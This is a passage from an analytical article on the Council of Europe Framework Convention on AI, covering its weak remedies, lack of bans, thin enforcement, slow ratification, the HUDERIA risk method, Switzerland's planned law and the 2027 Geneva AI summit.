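1. The system must have the potential to significantly affect human rights. Each state decides whether it does.
2. If so, the state must make sure that the office documents relevant information about the system and gives it to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", to her.
3. If the system made or "substantially informed" the decision, the information must be sufficient for her to contest it. Each state also decides what "substantially informed" means.
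4. She must have an effective possibility to complain to a competent authority.
5. If the system significantly affects her enjoyment of human rights, she must have the procedural safeguards that existing international and domestic law provides.

CAHAI had recommended a right to human review of such decisions, and Schneider's zero draft included one, but the adopted articles do not. The explanatory report mentions human review only as an example of a safeguard, so the woman cannot rely on the treaty alone to get an official to review her case.

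Her position also depends on where she lives. Under the general duty to provide remedies, a state must provide them only to the extent that its international obligations already require. The United States, for instance, has never ratified the UN covenant that contains the right to social security. Federal states may also make a reservation, the only kind the treaty allows, for matters their regions control. The central government must still apply the treaty itself but need only encourage the regions to do so. Where regional governments run welfare, that could leave her without most of these protections.

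The example supports Schneider's claim that the treaty creates no new substantive rights. The woman gains no right to housing support, and the articles don't give her a right to human review either. The explanatory report states the same intention, though it also refers to "specific new obligations" on remedies. States therefore take on new duties, mainly to document AI systems and give people information, and these could determine whether she can use an existing right in practice.

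### Bans and moratoria

In February 2024, Schneider had announced a "clear signal" against certain AI practices. The final text does not prohibit any practice, but under Article 16(4), each Party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

This leaves the state to decide whether a use is incompatible and then whether to ban it or respond in some other way. A government could conclude that a form of mass surveillance is incompatible with human rights, assess the need for a ban and choose a milder measure without breaching this paragraph. The drafters advise states to consider a ban only where the risk is unacceptable, and to set up a review procedure so that they can lift it. Governments could already ban AI systems without a treaty. The new duty is to consider a ban,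 though Penninckx presented the paragraph as a "possibility" for authorities to draw "red lines". PACE had proposed that states put in place limitations or even bans, but the adopted text does not include this proposal.

The clearest signal is in the preamble, where the signatories oppose the use of AI "for repressive purposes" in violation of human rights law, including through unlawful surveillance and censorship. Even this is milder than one option in the December 2023 draft, which, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, would have condemned the "documented and ongoing" use of AI for repression by some states, often with private-sector tools. Schneider's phrase fairly describes the preamble, at least on surveillance, but not the articles.

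### Enforcement

Critics of very different kinds say that the treaty is weak. Although the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) was part of the EU delegation, it warned in March 2024 that the draft could prove a "missed opportunity" for a strong and effective legal framework. AlgorithmWatch feared "a free pass" for corporations. After the adoption, the civil society group ECNL compared the result to an "(empty) eggshell" in *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* (2024). Hoxtell expects the gaps on companies and national security to limit the treaty's effectiveness.

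Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each Party must report on how it applies the treaty to public and private actors. It must also have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. This could be a data protection authority or an equality body. The drafters also accept oversight functions inside government bodies, so the independence requirement is less demanding than it first appears.

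The Conference of the Parties, in which every Party has a seat, reviews how the treaty is working. It can recommend interpretations, propose amendments and hold public hearings. Its recommendations are not binding, and amendments take effect only once every Party has accepted them. The Conference has no fixed timetable. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. Parties that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or find another peaceful means of settling the dispute, because neither can take the other to court under the treaty. The treaty imposes no fines, and a Party can leave at three months' notice.

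In his Chatham House essay, Schneider wrote that periodic reports on "the measures taken by each signatory" should make states more accountable. This overstated the duty, because only Parties must report, and a government that signs but never ratifies is not a Party. The drafters only encourage Parties to invite signatories to share information.

In the same essay, he answered the critics by repeating that flexibility would attract more countries. He added that Europe could not simply transfer its court-based system to a global treaty. His supporters told Swissinfo that Council of Europe conventions are generally abstract because each government has to implement them in its legal system. David Fairchild, a Canadian official, said at the December 2024 session that most states had no AI legislation, so the negotiators were creating a minimum standard where none existed. He thought the result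 could have been stronger or weaker. PACE also accepted that the provisions were general and abstract because of diverse legal and political traditions, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

Stoyanova (2025) supports this view on legal grounds in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Stoyanova finds that the drafters lowered protection during the negotiations, but argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak. States must keep AI consistent with human rights law, and the treaty's principles can help to develop that law. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other treaties when interpreting its own convention. A judge in Strasbourg could therefore use the transparency principle in a case about a refused benefit, even though nobody can sue there under the AI treaty itself.

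The principles are general and states choose their own methods because the treaty has to fit different legal systems. That does not explain why international review is weak. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, in force since 1998, also consists largely of broad principles, yet a committee of independent experts examines each state's reports. The AI treaty has no such committee, although the Conference of the Parties may propose ways to bring in experts.

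The Conference could still make up for some of this. It must adopt its rules of procedure within twelve months of the treaty's entry into force, and these will determine what the reports contain. Hoxtell expects the first states that ratify to set the precedents and thinks they face a dilemma, because demanding disclosure would make the treaty more effective but could deter others from joining. Adopting the rules also requires consensus, so a single Party that persists in its objection can block a stricter system.

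## Signature, ratification and Schneider's work since September 2024

The Framework Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, which is why Schneider also calls it the Vilnius Convention. Nine states (Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union signed that day. In his Luxembourg slides, Schneider counted 36 countries by adding the EU's 27 members to the nine states.

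The figure is a fair measure of where the treaty might apply, but it overstates progress towards entry into force because the EU signed once for all its members. Jasper Finke, who headed the German delegation to the CAI, said at the EuroDIG forum in May 2025 that EU countries will neither sign nor ratify separately, according to Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025).

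### Four ratifications short

The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be Council of Europe member states. On 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU made that ratification on 15 May 2026 at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from the 19 member states outside the EU.

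| Group | Signed | Not signed |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The EU, for its 27 members (ratified) | |
| The 19 other Council of Europe members | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Türkiye |
| The 11 non-member states in the negotiation | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru |

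Even if four states had ratified the day after that count, the three-month waiting period would have lasted into 2027, so web pages that describe the treaty as already in force are wrong.

Eleven states signed between November 2024 and June 2026. Three of the last four, Bosnia and Herzegovina, North Macedonia and Albania, are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act before joining anyway, so their signatures extend the treaty's reach only a little. The threshold for entry into force is low enough that Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino, with fewer than a million people between them, could meet it. Entry into force would matter legally, because the Conference of the Parties could then start work, but it would be little evidence that Schneider had achieved a global treaty.

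Five of the eleven non-member states have signed. Canada and Japan did so on 11 February 2025, and Uruguay, the only Latin American signatory, followed in September.

The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified. The database shows no American step since then to ratify or to withdraw the signature. The next administration set other priorities. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance stressed that his government would do everything to defend American leadership in AI, according to released government papers from two Swiss ministries, UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026). Ratification would normally also need the consent of two thirds of the Senate.

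The United States signed the convention in Vilnius, which seemed to support Schneider's case for a looser text. But it is not bound by the treaty until it ratifies, while the concessions that negotiators made to win its support remain in the text for everyone else.

In February 2026, Schneider told an audience in New Delhi that he hoped the treaty would enter into force "very soon", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026). In October 2026, the EU was still the only signatory to have ratified it.

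By March 2026, when he promoted the treaty to ministers and telecoms companies in Barcelona, Schneider no longer held a formal post in the committee. Mario Hernández-Ramos had taken over as chair, and Schneider had served as vice-chair and then left that position too, according to the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider speaks on global AI readiness at Mobile World Congress* (2026). A new steering committee on digital technologies, CDNET, now looks after the treaty, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence* page. Schneider is vice-director and co-director of international relations at OFCOM.

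### HUDERIA

The treaty requires states to have measures for assessing the risks of AI systems but does not prescribe a method. Finke, speaking in a personal capacity, attributed the abstract wording partly to governments having only about a year and a half to negotiate. Schneider had stressed that the wording needed to fit many legal systems. Public offices and companies that want to follow the treaty need more practical guidance, and the CAI wrote HUDERIA to provide it. The committee adopted the method in November 2024, two months after Schneider's chairmanship ended.

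HUDERIA has four parts. A welfare office that wants to use AI to assess applications for housing support would go through them in this order:

1. In the context-based risk analysis, the office records what the system will decide and about whom, and how its developers built it. The result helps the office judge how much further work the system deserves.
2. In the stakeholder engagement process, it identifies the people whom the system could affect, such as tenants with irregular incomes, and asks them what could go wrong.
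3. In the risk and impact assessment, it rates each possible harm by scale, scope, probability and reversibility. A wrong refusal that ends in an eviction is grave and hard to undo, even if it happens to few people.
4. In the mitigation plan, it decides how to prevent or reduce the harm, for example by having an official check every refusal, and how people can obtain redress.

The office repeats the exercise as the system changes, because an update may make a fair tool unfair.

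HUDERIA is not binding, and a state can comply with the treaty by using another method. According to Jordi Ascensi-Sala, who heads Andorra's delegation, its purpose is to connect legal principles with technical practice and get developers, officials and affected people to talk to each other. He said at the EuroDIG session that engineering schools teach students how to build bridges but not the consequences of building them.

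The method depends heavily on judgement, so two offices could assess the same software and disagree about how reversible a harm is. At the same session Murielle Popa-Fabre, an adviser on generative AI, described a different approach in China, where a developer must show before release that a system gives acceptable answers to 90 per cent of 1,000 test questions. An inspector can check such a threshold much more easily, but it applies only to what the questions cover, and there is no obvious pass mark for a fair decision on housing.

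The bigger obstacle may be that a small town is unlikely to have staff who can run all four steps. In May 2025 the committee was still developing visual guides, training materials and shared libraries for small companies and municipalities.

### Switzerland's own law

In February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided to ratify the treaty and adapt Swiss law to it. Switzerland signed on 27 March. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) summarises the interim report on the government's plans, published on 28 October 2026. General rules will cover only areas that touch fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. Other legal changes will be made sector by sector as far as possible. Industry standards, guidelines and voluntary commitments will cover the rest, and OFCOM has produced a "toolbox" to help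 associations and companies write their own codes.

The policy is the Federal Council's, and the Federal Office of Justice, not OFCOM, is responsible for the binding part. Schneider does not commit himself to the policy's details in his speeches, but its approach closely matches what he recommends to other countries, which is a few general principles supplemented by sectoral rules.

In Switzerland, Schurter (2026) criticises the plan in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, accusing Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for OFCOM, of wanting weak regulation. About 30 members of parliament founded a group on AI in October 2026, before the debate on the new law, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026).

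The voluntary codes deserve the most scrutiny, given CAHAI's doubts about self-regulation. The Swiss plan combines them with binding law, but a company whose AI system is covered by neither the rights-related rules nor a sectoral law would have only a code to follow, and it could decline to sign. The number of such companies will depend on the draft law, which goes out to public consultation in spring 2027.

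On that timetable, Switzerland looks unlikely to ratify the treaty before 2028, because the government must revise the draft after the consultation and then send it to parliament. Swiss ratification is therefore unlikely to help bring the treaty into force soon.

### How far the engine comparison goes

In New Delhi, Schneider extended his earlier comparison of AI with engines (*From New Delhi to Geneva*, 2026). He said that engines automated physical labour and AI automates cognitive labour. After 200 years, thousands of norms apply to engines, including unwritten social norms and protections for people affected by the machines. No single institution governs all of this, and Schneider does not expect one to govern AI. He would mainly regulate how people use AI and its effects, rather than the technology itself.

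This argument is persuasive for everyday uses. A hospital and a bank may run software on the same language model, but a wrong diagnosis and an unfair refusal of credit are different harms, and the people who know how to detect them work for different authorities. A single detailed AI law would have to duplicate much of medical and banking law or ignore it.

The comparison is weaker for the underlying model. Schneider warned in his Luxembourg slides that "AI-systems are not engines, data is not oil", partly because AI is so easy to copy. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies the way a carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes. A fault in a popular model may also appear in every product that relies on it, including those used in hospitals and banks, before any of their regulators has seen a pattern.

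His contrast between air and road traffic supports the same conclusion. Aviation has the more uniform rules because aircraft routinely cross borders. AI crosses them even more easily, so by that reasoning it needs rules at least as uniform, and the Framework Convention falls far short of that. Schneider's more modest aim is that national rules should be "although not identical, but at least interoperable", so that a developer whose system satisfies one country's rules need not start again to satisfy another's. Shared principles help but are not enough. Even if Japan and the UK both ratified the treaty, Japan would not have to accept a risk assessment that a British regulator had approved. That would require common technical standards or mutual recognition agreements, and Schneider does say that the treaty needs many more norms to complement it.

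Schneider's comparison of AI to engines is compatible with regulating the technology itself, so his preference for regulating uses and effects needs a separate argument. He mentions norms for "the engines themselves". Emission limits, for instance, apply to a type of engine before anyone knows where a particular driver will go. The equivalent for AI would be tests that a powerful model must pass before release, whatever its later use.

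Engine law developed over two centuries, often after accidents, and Schneider notes that it is still changing. He concludes that AI needs "more agile forms of governance". The treaty is a poor example of this, because governments took about two years to negotiate it and it was still not in force more than two years after the signing ceremony.

### Many forums, many voices

In New Delhi, Schneider argued that no single institution can govern AI, so people will have to "live with a certain complexity". He listed bodies that already discuss the subject, including the UN's Internet Governance Forum, the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the OECD, and promised to build on them instead of duplicating them.

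The drawback is that poor countries and small charities cannot send people to all these meetings, as large governments and companies can. Schneider acknowledged this and said that Switzerland would work with DiploFoundation and the Geneva Internet Platform to help communities with fewer resources find out where decisions are being made. That is useful, but these communities would still need money to send delegates.

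Switzerland also has an interest in keeping the existing forums. The ITU is based in Geneva. UVEK and EDA warned in their papers that UN headquarters was trying to move parts of digital policy, including AI governance, to New York, and that Gulf and European countries were trying to attract international organisations. Schneider's argument may still be right, but Switzerland's interest is a reason not to treat it as the view of a disinterested mediator.

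He also presents the Council of Europe's work as a model of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, academics and civil society take part alongside governments. At a side event in India, he stressed the importance of including them, according to the Council of Europe's *Thomas Schneider, former Vice-Chair of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. In his slides, he counts more than 70 outside representatives and says they proposed text "until the very last day of negotiations". But the drafting group was closed to them, so his account is much more accurate about whom governments consulted than about who negotiated.

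### The Geneva summit

Schneider was in New Delhi to present Switzerland as the next host of the global AI summits, a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Federal Council had declared its interest in June 2025, and President Guy Parmelin announced there that the 2027 summit would take place in Geneva, as Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported. The next day, Schneider said the Swiss did not want "to make a show" and had not yet chosen the summit's focus. They would first look for areas where governments shared a vision and were willing to make progress.

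According to the ministries' papers, OFCOM provides the project leadership for the Geneva summit. Schneider led the CAI, but he does not lead the summit preparations. On 12 August 2026 the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead them. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat bestimmt Delegierte für Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027 and the cost as about six million francs. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the main themes are AI as a driver of prosperity and its responsible development and use.

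The ministries promised a "central role" for the multistakeholder community, whose recommendations are to feed into the ministers' discussions. However, their list of sponsor benefits offers a panel seat in the official programme to partners paying at least 250,000 francs. Civil society groups can rarely afford this, so the organisers will need to reserve places for them if the promise is to mean much.

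The main dispute in Bern is whether the summit should address the gravest risks of AI. In autumn 2026 Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat in the National Council (the lower house of parliament), tabled a motion with 14 colleagues. It would instruct the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, to use the summit to start a process towards a binding agreement on severe risks from particularly capable AI. The Federal Council opposed the motion but shared part of its concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

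It supports a separate motion from members of all parliamentary groups, which asks for an ambitious summit and funding for it. The Green politician Andrey, who backs the motion, calls in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (2026) for an international framework for extreme risks, similar to the frameworks for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemicals. He points out that developers still largely test their own models, and proposes that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity become an independent testing body. He also thinks the next summit would be too late, because AI systems are becoming more powerful within weeks and months.

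Andrey's comparison leads to a different kind of rule from Schneider's. Inspectors track nuclear material wherever it is, because waiting until someone misuses it may be too late. If the most capable AI models are dangerous in that way, rules on particular uses would come too late for them, though such rules could still work well for hospitals and banks. Schneider's slides mention fears that society as a whole could lose control of AI, but his New Delhi speech refers only to "legitimate concerns and risks" and does not propose an agreement on severe risks.

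Schneider's plan to start where governments already agree makes some result in Geneva more likely, but it could also keep the hardest subject, severe risks, off the agenda. A binding agreement on the most powerful systems would need the participation of the countries that build them, and the Framework Convention shows that negotiators may give up a lot for an American signature and still not get a ratification. The ministries expect working groups to prepare declarations or agreements before the two-day summit. If none of those groups takes up severe risks, ministers will have little to decide on the subject there.
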